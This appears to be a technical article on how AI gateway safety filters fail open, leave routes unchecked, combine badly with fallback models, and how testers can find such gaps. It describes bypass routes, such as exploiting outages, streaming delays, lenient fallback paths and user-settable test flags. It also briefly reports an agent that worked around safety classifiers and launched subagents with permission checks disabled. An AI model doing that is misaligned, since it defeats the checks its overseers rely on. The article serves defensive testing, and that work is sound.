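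The unfiltered reply has the success status code 200 and an ordinary reason for ending, so software that checks only those two fields will treat the answer as filtered. The only sign that it wasn't filtered is an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. The sample reply from 2024 puts it in a field called "content_filter_result", while the newer sample uses "content_filter_results". The singular may have been a mistake in the documentation, but code that follows the older sample could check the wrong field.

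Some protection remains during an outage. The main model can still refuse, and Microsoft says the filter doesn't run on the completion in this case, so the check on the prompt may still have run. A customer can also make its application fail closed by withholding any answer that carries the error object or sending that answer to another checker. If the answer is streamed, though, the user may have read the text before the application finds the error object.

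### What an outage costs either way

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and its filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If the service fails open, about 10,000 requests a day go unchecked.

Even if an average of only one request in a thousand goes unchecked, those requests cluster in outages. An outage rate of 0.1% amounts to 86 seconds a day, or almost nine hours a year, during which nearly every request is unchecked. If the whole year's downtime came in one outage, 3.65 million requests would go through unchecked on the same day. A disallowed request sent at a random moment has a 0.1% chance of arriving during an outage, but someone who notices the outage can send a hundred while it lasts.

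If the service fails closed, it refuses those 10,000 requests a day instead. Let $d$ be the share of requests that are disallowed, $H$ the average harm from letting one of them through unchecked, and $C$ the cost of turning away a harmless one. Failing closed is the better choice when

$$dH > (1-d)\,C.$$

If one request in a thousand is disallowed, the service turns away 9,990 harmless requests to stop 10 disallowed ones, so turning them all away is worthwhile only if $H$ is at least 999 times $C$. If the main model would refuse eight of those ten anyway, the filter stops only two, and $H$ would have to be about 5,000 times $C$. The harm from help with biological weapons easily exceeds that, while the harm from an occasional rude joke in a recipe app falls well short.

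The formula takes the length of the outage as given, but users can sometimes influence it. A filter is more likely to exceed its time limit under heavy load or on a long input. If a late verdict counts as a pass, anyone who can slow the filter down can get around it, as in the downgrade attacks on browsers.

### Defaults in current products

Vendors have settled this trade-off differently. *Guardrail Behavior* covers failed checks in AISIX, an AI gateway with an open-source edition. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* and TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* cover them for those companies' gateways. The Databricks feature was in beta as of May 2026.

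| Product | When a check fails or times out | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | The request completes unfiltered, with an error marker | The application can look for the marker and withhold the answer |
| AISIX | Blocks by default since version 0.11.0; earlier versions let requests through by default | The operator can choose to fail open |
| Databricks | Blocks | A log-only mode, for trying out a new check, blocks nothing |
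| TrueFoundry | Blocks or lets through, depending on the strategy the operator picks | A log-only strategy blocks nothing |

AISIX reversed its default, so operators who had never changed the setting got the opposite behaviour when they upgraded. The gateway's documentation also warns of a change that affects operators who did change it. Keyword and personal-data filters used to ignore the fail-open setting but now follow it. If an operator once switched it on for such a filter, then after an upgrade the filter will let through content the gateway can't read. Operators can avoid the first problem by writing the setting out explicitly, but they can avoid the second only by reviewing old settings.

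TrueFoundry calls the strategy that blocks violations but ignores errors "the safest default". "Safest" here refers to uptime, because the application keeps running if the company that supplies the check has an outage. TrueFoundry recommends the strict strategy for customers who need strict compliance.

Databricks' gateway fails closed, which can take an application out of service. The gateway uses a language model as the checker and gives each check up to 30 seconds, in two attempts of 15. It blocks the request if the checker's reply is missing or unreadable. A customer's own checker runs with its owner's permissions, so if the owner loses access to the underlying model, every check fails and the application stops answering.

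Databricks suggests giving the checker a backup model that takes over after a rate limit or server error. This is often better than choosing whether to fail open or closed, because requests still get checked. The backup has to be about as strict as the first checker, or an outage will quietly loosen the policy.

An operator that fails open needs a record of each bypass. AISIX logs the cause, such as a timeout at a particular supplier, and counts bypasses so that operators can set an alert. An empty entry doesn't prove that the gateway checked everything, though, because some routes scan damaged text as well as they can and log nothing.

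Software engineers knew about this kind of fault long before language models. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws, lists it as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". The entry covers any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state when a more secure one is available. This includes the browsers that retried with old encryption and a filter that passes whatever it can't check. In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of web application risks, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its Top 10 and included failing open in that category.

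### Verdicts that arrive late

A working check can still return its verdict too late. If an input check takes $c$ seconds and the main model needs $m$ seconds to produce its first word, running the check first makes the user wait $c+m$ seconds. If the gateway starts both together and holds the answer until the verdict arrives, the user waits only for the slower of the two. With $c$ = 0.3 and $m$ = 0.5, this cuts the wait from 0.8 to 0.5 seconds with no loss of protection.

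The protection works only if the gateway holds the answer until the check finishes. If the gateway releases text as soon as it has any, and the check takes 2 seconds, the user sees 1.5 seconds of unchecked output. At 50 tokens a second, that is 75 tokens, enough for a short answer.

TrueFoundry's gateway validates input while the model is working and cancels the model request if validation fails, although according to another passage in its overview, input checks always run before the request goes to the model. The order matters for a check on personal data, because by the time the check fails during generation, the model's provider already has the data. To prevent this, TrueFoundry lets the operator redact the data in an earlier step that must finish before the model request starts.

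Agents need a stricter order of checks and actions, because their actions may be irreversible. A gateway can discard a partial answer, but it can't restore a database table that an agent has deleted. TrueFoundry runs its checks on a tool call before the tool starts.

Streaming creates the same problem for output checks, because the model hasn't finished the text that the check needs to judge. By default, Azure OpenAI collects the answer in chunks and checks each one before releasing it. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, an asynchronous filter instead sends the text immediately and checks it afterwards. If the text breaks the policy, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees that the signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) listed this filter as coming soon,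 and it is now open to all customers.

A thousand characters is about 170 words, so a parent using the bedtime-story app could read a violent passage aloud before the app removed it. Microsoft recommends that applications redact such text once the signal arrives. This works on a screen that the developer controls, but a program that saves the stream keeps everything it received. The delay also does more harm when the text contains a password or a dangerous formula, which the user can keep, than when it contains an insult that disappears after a few seconds.

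Microsoft suggests the asynchronous option for internal developer tools and creative writing assistants, and the default for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar pair of modes for Amazon's Bedrock service. By default, Bedrock holds each chunk until the scan finishes. The faster mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user would already have received it.

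TrueFoundry skips output checks on streamed answers. A developer who turns on streaming to make an application feel quicker therefore also turns off its output checks, perhaps without the knowledge of the colleague who set them up. AISIX holds a streamed answer until the check has run. For some kinds of check, it limits how much text it will hold, with an adjustable default of 262,144 bytes, and blocks longer answers. An operator can configure it to send longer answers unscanned instead, and it doesn't log these as bypasses because the operator chose that setting.

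### Traffic that no check reads

AISIX runs no checks on its file routes. Uploads and downloads pass through unchanged, whatever filters the operator has set up. The usage record leaves the fields for check results empty and contains no warning. The documentation states this and recommends that operators screen files before they reach the gateway.

Batch jobs widen this gap. In OpenAI's batch service, a customer uploads a file of requests, submits a short instruction that names the file, and later downloads a file of answers. AISIX checks the instruction but not the files, so a thousand requests could pass through the gateway unchecked, although the provider's own filters would still apply.

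Images and sound are another common gap. AISIX checks the text prompt used to generate an image or video, but not the result. Azure's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, and TrueFoundry runs no checks on speech or live voice requests.

Even on a route that has a check, the check may cover only part of the request. Databricks' input check covers the text of the user's latest message, but not earlier messages, images or tool results. If a user spreads a disallowed request over several harmless-looking messages, the check never covers all of it at once. In 2024, Azure also checked only the latest user message for its four harm categories.

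Checking only part of a conversation can be sensible, because many applications resend the whole conversation with every request. If a filter reads all of it, one old message that matches a rule will block every later message, however innocent. AISIX reads everything by default, but it lets operators limit the check to whatever comes after the model's last reply. The gateway still forwards the older messages to the model, so this setting relies on the application to resend only messages that were already checked. TrueFoundry points out that reading only the last message is riskier with agents, because an agent can add several new messages to one request.

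Long inputs can also exceed what a checker accepts. A checker that reads only the first 10,000 characters of a 100,000-character document misses 90% of it. TrueFoundry splits long text into pieces so that the checker reads all of it, but a harmful passage split across two pieces may look harmless in each. Overlapping the pieces would help but would require more checking. Language also limits coverage, though less visibly. As of 2024, Microsoft had trained and tested Azure's text filters for the four harm categories on eight languages, and warned that quality might vary in others.

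Some gaps come from where an operator attaches a check. In AISIX, a check attached to one model doesn't run when a request reaches that model through a group. Suppose the publisher of the story app attaches a violence check to model A, then later creates a group containing A and a backup and points the app at the group. The check no longer runs, even on stories that A writes, unless the publisher attaches it to the group or to the whole environment.

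Developers can make a similar mistake in Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, a filter setting assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's setting, which the agent would otherwise inherit. In Microsoft's example, the agent's setting has no violence check on tool calls, so neither the calls nor the tools' replies are checked for violence. The same documentation describes the "Low" threshold as flagging everything from low severity upward, but also as the least restrictive choice. These descriptions contradict each other, and a developer who trusts the second could choose the opposite of what they want.

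A company can also restrict one product and overlook another built on the same model. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The company limited Grok's image tools on the social network X to paying subscribers, but Reuters reported that the separate Grok app still made images for people without a subscription. Days later, X announced that the Grok account on its network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The Guardian then found that the standalone version of Grok would still make such edits.

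The first measure restricted who could use the tool but not what it could produce, so it would have been weak even if it had covered every product. The second addressed the content but did not cover every product. If the company had put the check in front of the image model itself, it would have applied to every product that used the model.

CWE-424, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", fits these cases better than CWE-636, because nothing has failed. It covers software that guards one way to a restricted function and leaves another open. The remedy is to list every route to the model and refuse traffic on any route without a check, which applies the principle of fail-safe defaults. Databricks does this for requests that ask for several alternative answers at once. Its output checks can't handle such requests, so the gateway rejects them whenever an output check is on, which keeps customers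 from mistaking an unchecked answer for a checked one.

### When one check can overrule another

Operators often use two checks so that one can catch what the other misses. Whether this helps depends on how the software combines the verdicts.

LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* compares two ways to run checks in the LiteLLM gateway. In a simple policy, all checks run and any failure blocks the request. In a flow, the checks run in order, and the operator sets what happens after each pass or failure. In one example, a fast filter runs first, and the gateway allows any request that passes it. Requests that fail go to a stricter filter, and the gateway allows those that pass there. The second filter can therefore overrule the first filter's rejections, but it never sees the requests that the first one wrongly passed.

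Suppose check A stops 90% of disallowed requests and 3% of harmless ones, check B stops 95% and 1% respectively, and their mistakes are independent.

| Setup | Disallowed requests that pass | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 3% |
| B alone | 5% | 1% |
| Either check can block | 0.5% | 4% |
| A first, and B can overrule it | 14.5% | 0.03% |

In the last row, the system blocks a request only if both checks stop it, so it blocks $0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$ of disallowed requests. The pair lets more of them through than either check alone. An operator who added B to strengthen the policy has weakened it, although the system now blocks very few harmless requests.

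Another of LiteLLM's examples repeats a failed check and allows the request if the second run passes. The stated purpose is to recover from timeouts and rate limits, but the guide has one setting for what to do after a failure and none specifically for errors, so a real violation would also get a second run. This makes no difference if the check always gives the same verdict, but a language model's verdict can vary, so a second run raises the chance that a violation gets through. A safer design would repeat a check only when it returned no verdict.

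Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that looks much like LiteLLM's first example. A classifier that uses little computing power screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run Anthropic's baseline exchange classifier on all traffic. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 5,000 of every 10 million requests, but that rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through.

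The second stage can also overrule the first in Anthropic's design, but the design avoids the weakness in the table by giving the two stages different jobs. The first only has to flag anything suspicious, so its developers can let it flag many harmless requests. The second has more context and corrects those mistakes. If the first stage flags 99% of disallowed requests and 10% of harmless ones, and check B is the second stage, about 6% of disallowed requests pass, nearly as few as with B alone, and only 0.1% of harmless ones are blocked. B also has to examine only about a tenth of the traffic. These figures are invented, but no such pair can catch a request that the first stage misses, so an operator who copies the design with an ordinary fast filter in front will get the poor result in the table.

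Failing closed also blocks fewer harmless requests in a two-stage system. If the second stage goes down, the service can treat every flag from the first as final. In this example, it would refuse about a tenth of harmless requests until the second stage recovered, while a service with only check B would have to refuse all of them while B was down.

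## How the routes are tested

To find out how permissive a service is, a tester has to follow disallowed requests through every retry, rewrite and fallback and read the final output. The tester first lists the service's paths, then states a rule that every path must obey. Next, the tester sends the same requests down each path and deliberately breaks parts of the system to see whether the rule still holds.

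### Listing the paths

The publisher of the bedtime-story app can find most of the app's paths by searching its code for every call to a model provider and reading the gateway's configuration, including the default settings. Suppose it finds six paths. Model A is the strict commercial model, B is the lenient story model, and C is a backup that the publisher has tested and approved.

| Path | Where the publisher finds it | Model | Output check |
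|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary request | Application code | A | Yes |
| 2. Streamed request from the phone app | Phone app code | A | Yes, in chunks |
| 3. Backup during an outage | Gateway's general fallback list | C | Yes |
| 4. Over-long input | Gateway's list for long inputs | C | Yes |
| 5. Weekend stories, written overnight | Scheduled batch job | A | None |
| 6. "Try again" button | Old error handler | B | None |

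Paths 5 and 6 are the kind that developers overlook. In its list of common pitfalls, Anthropic reminds developers to configure fallbacks in retry handlers, error-recovery branches and background workers. It also warns that the setting doesn't carry over to model calls inside a tool, and that a shared switch can drift out of sync and leave a request without a fallback. The list is meant to keep requests answered, but a developer who forgets the fallback in an error handler can just as easily forget the safety filter there.

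Some paths aren't in the customer's code. For example, Anthropic may change the fallback models it recommends, so a customer that wants a stable inventory should name the models itself and test those.

An agent can also create a path while it works. Anthropic found rare cases in its internal use where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases where it started subagents with permission checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A code search wouldn't find such a path, so the tester should compare the inventory with logs and bills. If a bill includes a model that isn't in the inventory, the inventory is missing a path.

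### The rule and the test requests

No path in the story app may return anything the publisher's policy forbids, whichever model answers and whichever check has failed. The rule uses the publisher's policy because the provider's may allow violent fiction. It covers everything a user can see, including streamed text that the app later removes. For an agent, it would also cover actions, such as sending a file.

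A service can satisfy this rule by refusing every request, so the tester also needs harmless requests and a minimum share that the service must answer. The publisher's test set has 200 disallowed requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmless ones should include borderline cases, such as the story in which a wolf swallows a grandmother, because almost any filter will allow a story about a picnic.

Anthropic has published a classification of cybersecurity requests that could help a tester build such a set:

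| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Let many through, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis | Let through |

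Reporting a separate refusal rate for each group is more informative than reporting one overall rate. More refusals in the low-risk group may mean that the provider has deliberately widened its safety margin, while more refusals in the benign group are false positives, whatever their cause.

The publisher should also withhold some of the requests from the developers who tune the filter. If the developers adjust the filter until it blocks all 200 disallowed requests, the test no longer shows how the filter handles new ones.

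### Comparing the paths

*Differential testing* means sending the same input to several versions of a system and comparing the results. The tester doesn't need to know the right result in advance. If path 1 refuses a request and path 6 answers it, either one of them is wrong or they follow different policies, and a person can find out which.

Suppose path 1 refuses 197 of the 200 disallowed requests and path 6 refuses 70. At least 127 requests get different results on the two paths. The inventory lists path 6 as using a lenient model with no output check, which probably explains the difference. For a smaller difference, the tester should first repeat the requests on both paths to rule out chance.

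Comparing streamed and ordinary requests could have exposed a gap in LiteLLM. According to the release notes for LiteLLM *v1.85.0* (May 2026), output checks attached to a particular model now also run on streamed answers. A tester who tried only ordinary requests on an earlier version could have seen every check work and missed the gap.

Test and production routes can also differ. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in a LiteLLM feature that lets privileged users write their own checks as program code. The test endpoint validated this code and ran it in isolation, but the production routes for creating and updating checks didn't apply the same protections. Testing only the test endpoint would have missed this difference. The entry rates the flaw as low severity, and an attacker would have needed high privileges to exploit it.

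Differential testing can't find a weakness that all the paths share. If every path uses the same input classifier and that classifier misses a request, all six may answer the same way. Someone therefore has to judge the answers themselves as well as the differences between them.

### Causing faults on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately making part of a system fail to see how the rest responds. The tester can put a stand-in server between the gateway and the provider and program it to produce each fault. The server simulates a timeout by not replying and an overload by returning a rate-limit error. It should simulate refusals in each form that real providers use, including a refusal with a success code. A stand-in for the classifier can return a malformed verdict, such as an empty reply or a category that doesn't exist.

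A tester can replace the filter with a stand-in that makes the system treat a harmless request as refused, then watch where the system sends the request next. This tests the routing safely, but it doesn't test whether the real filter would refuse a disallowed request, so the tester also needs runs with the real filter.

LiteLLM advises developers to trigger real provider errors in a non-production environment. For a fallback from a cheap, slower service tier to the standard one, it recommends testing a successful request, a capacity failure and a timeout. Developers should then make the backup fail too and check that the user gets an error after the configured number of attempts, since a faulty setup might retry forever. LiteLLM suggests repeating the tests with streaming, because a fallback may be unable to restart an answer cleanly once the user has received part of it. The same sequence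 works for safety tests if the tester also judges the output at each stage.

The tester has to confirm that the intended fault happened. LiteLLM's sample test for over-long inputs sends a prompt of about 320,000 tokens. If the account's quota is too low, the provider rejects the prompt for exceeding the rate limit, but the gateway reports an over-long input, so a developer could wrongly believe the length test had succeeded. LiteLLM also lets developers lower a model's declared input limit, for example to 10 tokens, so that an ordinary sentence triggers the error.

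Making a check fail can reveal serious faults. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of the LiteLLM gateway that connects models to outside tools. When the gateway failed to validate a user's key, a fallback could replace the failed result with an empty one, which let an attacker open an authenticated session with an arbitrary key. The entry scores the flaw at 8.8 out of 10. The flaw affects logins rather than content, but recovery code in a safety filter can have the same fault. A test that sends an invalid key and checks that it is rejected could have caught the LiteLLM flaw. The equivalent test for a safety filter simulates an unreadable verdict and checks that the request stops.

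### The test matrix

With 6 paths, 4 faults and 300 requests, a full test takes

$$6 \times 4 \times 300 = 7{,}200 \text{ runs}.$$

The tester also needs 1,800 runs without a fault for comparison, which brings the total to 9,000. If each run takes five seconds and the system handles ten at a time, the test takes 75 minutes.

The table shows results the publisher might get, with invented figures. A request may change paths during a run, so the table counts what finally reaches the user.

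| Starting path and fault | Disallowed requests answered (of 200) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1, no fault | 3 | 4 |
| Path 1, overload | 4 | 5 |
| Path 1, malformed verdict | 0 | 100 |
| Path 5, no fault | 21 | 2 |
| Path 6, no fault | 130 | 1 |

A malformed verdict makes the system fail closed and refuse every request, which gives the lowest bypass rate and the highest refusal rate for harmless requests. The publisher may accept that during a short fault. If a new version produced the same figures in normal use, it would look perfect in a report that gave only the bypass rate.

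Some combinations of path and fault don't exist. For example, Path 5 has no output check, so there is no output verdict to corrupt. The tester should record the missing check as a finding.

Faults can also happen together. Heavy traffic might overload the main model and slow the classifier at once, so that requests go to a backup while the check is failing. Four faults make six pairs, and testing every pair on every path with all 300 requests would take another 10,800 runs. Using a sample of 50 requests would reduce that to 1,800 and still find any large gap.

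### What a clean result proves

If a path has a bypass rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no bypasses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Disallowed requests tested, with no bypasses | Highest bypass rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
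| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even if 300 trials produce no bypasses, the true bypass rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 disallowed requests a month might answer 100 of them. Harmless requests don't count as trials, so even if the publisher found no bypasses with its 200 disallowed requests, it could claim only that the rate was probably below 1.5%.

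The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one request usually aren't. Suppose a tester sends 10 requests 30 times each and sees no bypasses in 300 runs. If every request were equally likely to get through, the limit would be about 1%. But if some requests always get through and the rest never do, the repeats add no information, and up to 26% of all disallowed requests could always get through. If requests vary as in the Beta distribution used earlier for repeated tries, the limit is about 2.1%.

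Repeats are still useful for finding out what happens when someone keeps sending the same request. They are a poor substitute for different requests when estimating the rate across all requests, and thirty slight rewordings of one request are not much better.

For the same reason, the publisher can't treat all 4,800 disallowed runs in the matrix as separate trials and claim a limit of 0.06%. The runs reuse the same 200 requests, and pooling them can obscure a bad path. Each of the 24 combinations needs its own limit. To be 95% sure that all 24 limits hold at once, the publisher would have to raise each one from 1.5% to about 3%.

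The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every bypass. If it misses a fifth of them, the limit of 1.5% rises to 1.9%. The result applies only to requests like those in the test set, which may be much plainer than real attempts, since someone who wants a disallowed answer will choose the wording most likely to get through.

### Why testing each part separately misleads

Testing two classifiers separately, however accurately, can't show how far their mistakes overlap, so it can't show how many disallowed requests will get past both. Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of disallowed requests and an output classifier misses 10% of disallowed answers. Of 200 disallowed requests, 20 would pass the first classifier and, if the mistakes were independent, 2 would pass both, a rate of 1%. But the 20 that pass the first may be unusually well disguised, and the answers to them may be hard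 to recognise too. If the second classifier misses half of those answers, 10 get through, a rate of 5%.

Component tests also leave out what happens after a refusal, as Anthropic's launch test of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers did.

Independent benchmark tests of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much a fallback's answers can change a result. The tests measured ability rather than safety, but they involved the same combination of classifiers, a main model and a fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, evaluators who used the API could either record a refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer. Vals AI, a model-testing company, published scores for both methods.

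| Vals AI test | With Opus 4.8's answers included | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The 38-point difference on GPQA Diamond comes from questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The overall index hardly changed, so the average alone would not have revealed the effect. Averages can also hide a bad fallback path if few requests reach it.

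Another company, Artificial Analysis, included the fallback answers in its scores. About 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8, and Fable came first with a blended score of 64.9. That score fairly describes what a customer using fallback would get, but it doesn't measure Fable alone.

Evaluators sometimes had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch as a separate event in its log, not in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. Those who did this for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed and 22.0% overall.

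Those figures don't fit easily with the evaluators' report that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. If all of those had gone to Opus 4.8, the combined rate would have been about 21%, but a rate of 22.0% is consistent with only about 15% of tasks going to Opus. The two counts may use different definitions. The tasks that Fable completed alone also aren't a random sample, because the classifiers removed many of the science tasks, so the difference between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure how much ability was lost in the switch.

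*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score measured without classifiers describes a model the public can't use, and that a score measured with them can go out of date because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Safety test results can go out of date for the same reason, so a tester should record the date, the model versions and the fallback settings, and repeat the test when the versions or settings change.

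### Tools and outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, publishes testing software called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how evaluators can include Anthropic's server-side fallback in a test. Inspect records which model produced each answer and counts the fallbacks in each test item, including those in subagents and in the models that score the answers.

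Without this option, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary output. The item usually scores zero, so it looks the same as a failure to do the task. In a test of dangerous abilities, an evaluator could then conclude that the model lacks an ability when the classifier had blocked the response, or miss what a fallback would have supplied.

Evaluators can instead have Inspect raise an error when a model refuses. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, so evaluators who want complete results must also set Inspect to continue after errors. An agent that runs in the same process as Inspect and catches all exceptions can keep the error from reaching Inspect.

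The model that scores the answers may refuse to score a harmful one. If the evaluator counts that refusal as "no harm found", the measured bypass rate will be too low. Inspect lets evaluators treat refusals by the scoring model differently from refusals by the model under test.

Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and in batch mode, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. An evaluator who misses the warning would test the model without its fallback and might report the result as if it applied to the whole system.

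Developers also use outside testers. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. After Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic said it was strengthening its work with the US government on pre-release testing. Quartz (2026) reported that designated government partners would get expanded early access to substantially more capable future models. Outside testers can find routes that a fixed set of requests misses, but a lack of reports may only mean that few people have looked.

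Anthropic's safeguards also include monitoring after an answer is sent and controls on who gets access. A test that only counts refusals can't measure these safeguards. A tester would have to find out how long the monitors took to notice the disallowed requests and what Anthropic did about the account that sent them.

### Grading a bypass

A count of bypasses treats a rude word in a story and working malware as equal. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) for grading ways around cybersecurity safeguards, a project it had begun with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores four things:

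- **Capability gain:** how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops at CJS-0. Graders can raise the level, for example, when there is no quick fix, when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, or when the finding combines with other open findings to increase the total risk. Combinations matter for fallbacks because a missing check on one path and a lenient model on another may be a serious problem together, even if each is tolerable alone.

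Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A grade can therefore go out of date even if the system hasn't changed.

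Developers have an interest in choosing a comparison that makes a bypass in their own product look minor. Anthropic relied on such a comparison in the dispute over the Amazon finding. It was probably right, but on a shared scale someone other than the developer should choose the tools for comparison. Techzine noted that OpenAI was absent from the list of partners, doubted that the industry would adopt the framework widely, and warned that rules written by Anthropic could lock customers in.

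An accidental bypass through a fallback could score high on ease and discoverability, since a user may only have to press "Try again". Its capability gain would depend on the model that answers. A violent story from the publisher's app would not help an attacker and would score CJS-0, although it breaks the product's main promise. The publisher needs its own scale, based on how disturbing the content is, how many children could see it and whether a harmless request can produce it.

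### What to log

A test covers only the requests and faults the tester thought of, so the service also needs to log what happens in real use. For each request, the log should include every refusal and its category, every model that tried to answer, the checks that ran, the model that produced the final answer, and the reason for any switch.

Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, with an alert on the gap between the two counts. If 100 requests are refused and the fallback answers 90, the gap is 10. Anthropic's concern is a growing gap, which may mean that the fallback has stopped working. A shrinking gap is also a safety warning. If the gap falls from 10 to 1 while refusals stay at 100, the fallback may be answering requests it used to refuse.

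The simple gap is too low when a conversation continues on the fallback model, because the later turns count as fallback answers but involve no new refusal. If 20 of the 90 conversations continue for one more turn, the fallback answers 110 times and the gap becomes −10, even though 10 users still got no answer. The gap is too high when two models refuse a request and a third answers it. The log then has two refusals and one answer, which adds one to the gap even though the user was helped. The operator can avoid both errors by giving each request an identifier and counting the requests that ended in a refusal.

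If Fable starts a streamed answer and a fallback model finishes it, the first message of the stream names Fable, so a program that logs only this message will record the wrong model. The record of attempts at the end of the stream is more reliable, but a fallback model listed there may also have refused. In a batch job, a refused request has the result type "succeeded", so the program has to check the reason the answer ended.

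UK AISI writes in its Inspect documentation that Anthropic's API doesn't report the category of the original refusal when a fallback answers, but Anthropic's current documentation shows the category in the marker at the point of the switch. An evaluator who needs the category should check a real response first.

LiteLLM stores the number of fallback attempts, the model group the user requested, and the group that answered. The gateway overwrites any values a client supplies for the first two, so users can't disguise a fallback as a direct answer. Those two fields are blank in log entries from before LiteLLM added them, and an analyst who reads the blanks as zero will undercount past fallbacks. The fields don't give the reason for a switch, so the operator also needs error records to distinguish refusals from outages.

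### Test hooks that users can reach

A *test hook* is a setting that makes a system behave unusually so that developers can test it. LiteLLM used to accept flags in a request that forced a fallback, with separate flags for policy refusals and over-long inputs, so developers could test fallbacks without causing a real failure. But if a gateway accepts such a flag from ordinary users, they can choose the fallback path whenever they like. In the story app, users could go straight to a more lenient model without waiting for an outage or a refusal.

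LiteLLM's gateway has removed these flags from incoming requests since version 1.85.0, but they still work when a developer calls the routing code directly in a test. The only reason given in the release notes is "Tighten router-settings-override and mock-testing trust". CodSpeed's *chore(proxy): tighten router-settings-override and mock-testing trust*, a page tracking the code change's effect on performance, links the change to a fixed list of test flags to remove but doesn't explain it further.

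Ordinary routing settings can cause similar trouble if requests can include them. NixOS's security notice *LiteLLM* describes a separate flaw in which the gateway didn't fully check routing settings in requests, including fallback lists. Any authenticated user could redirect a call to a server of their choice and make the gateway send its provider credentials there. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.

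The tester should add request settings to the inventory of paths. Using an ordinary user's key, the tester can send each setting that affects models, checks or fallbacks and confirm that the gateway ignores or rejects it. Without hooks, fault tests take more work and usually have to run on a copy of the system, which may be configured differently. The publisher can reduce that risk by building both systems from the same configuration files and repeating a few ordinary requests in production after each update.
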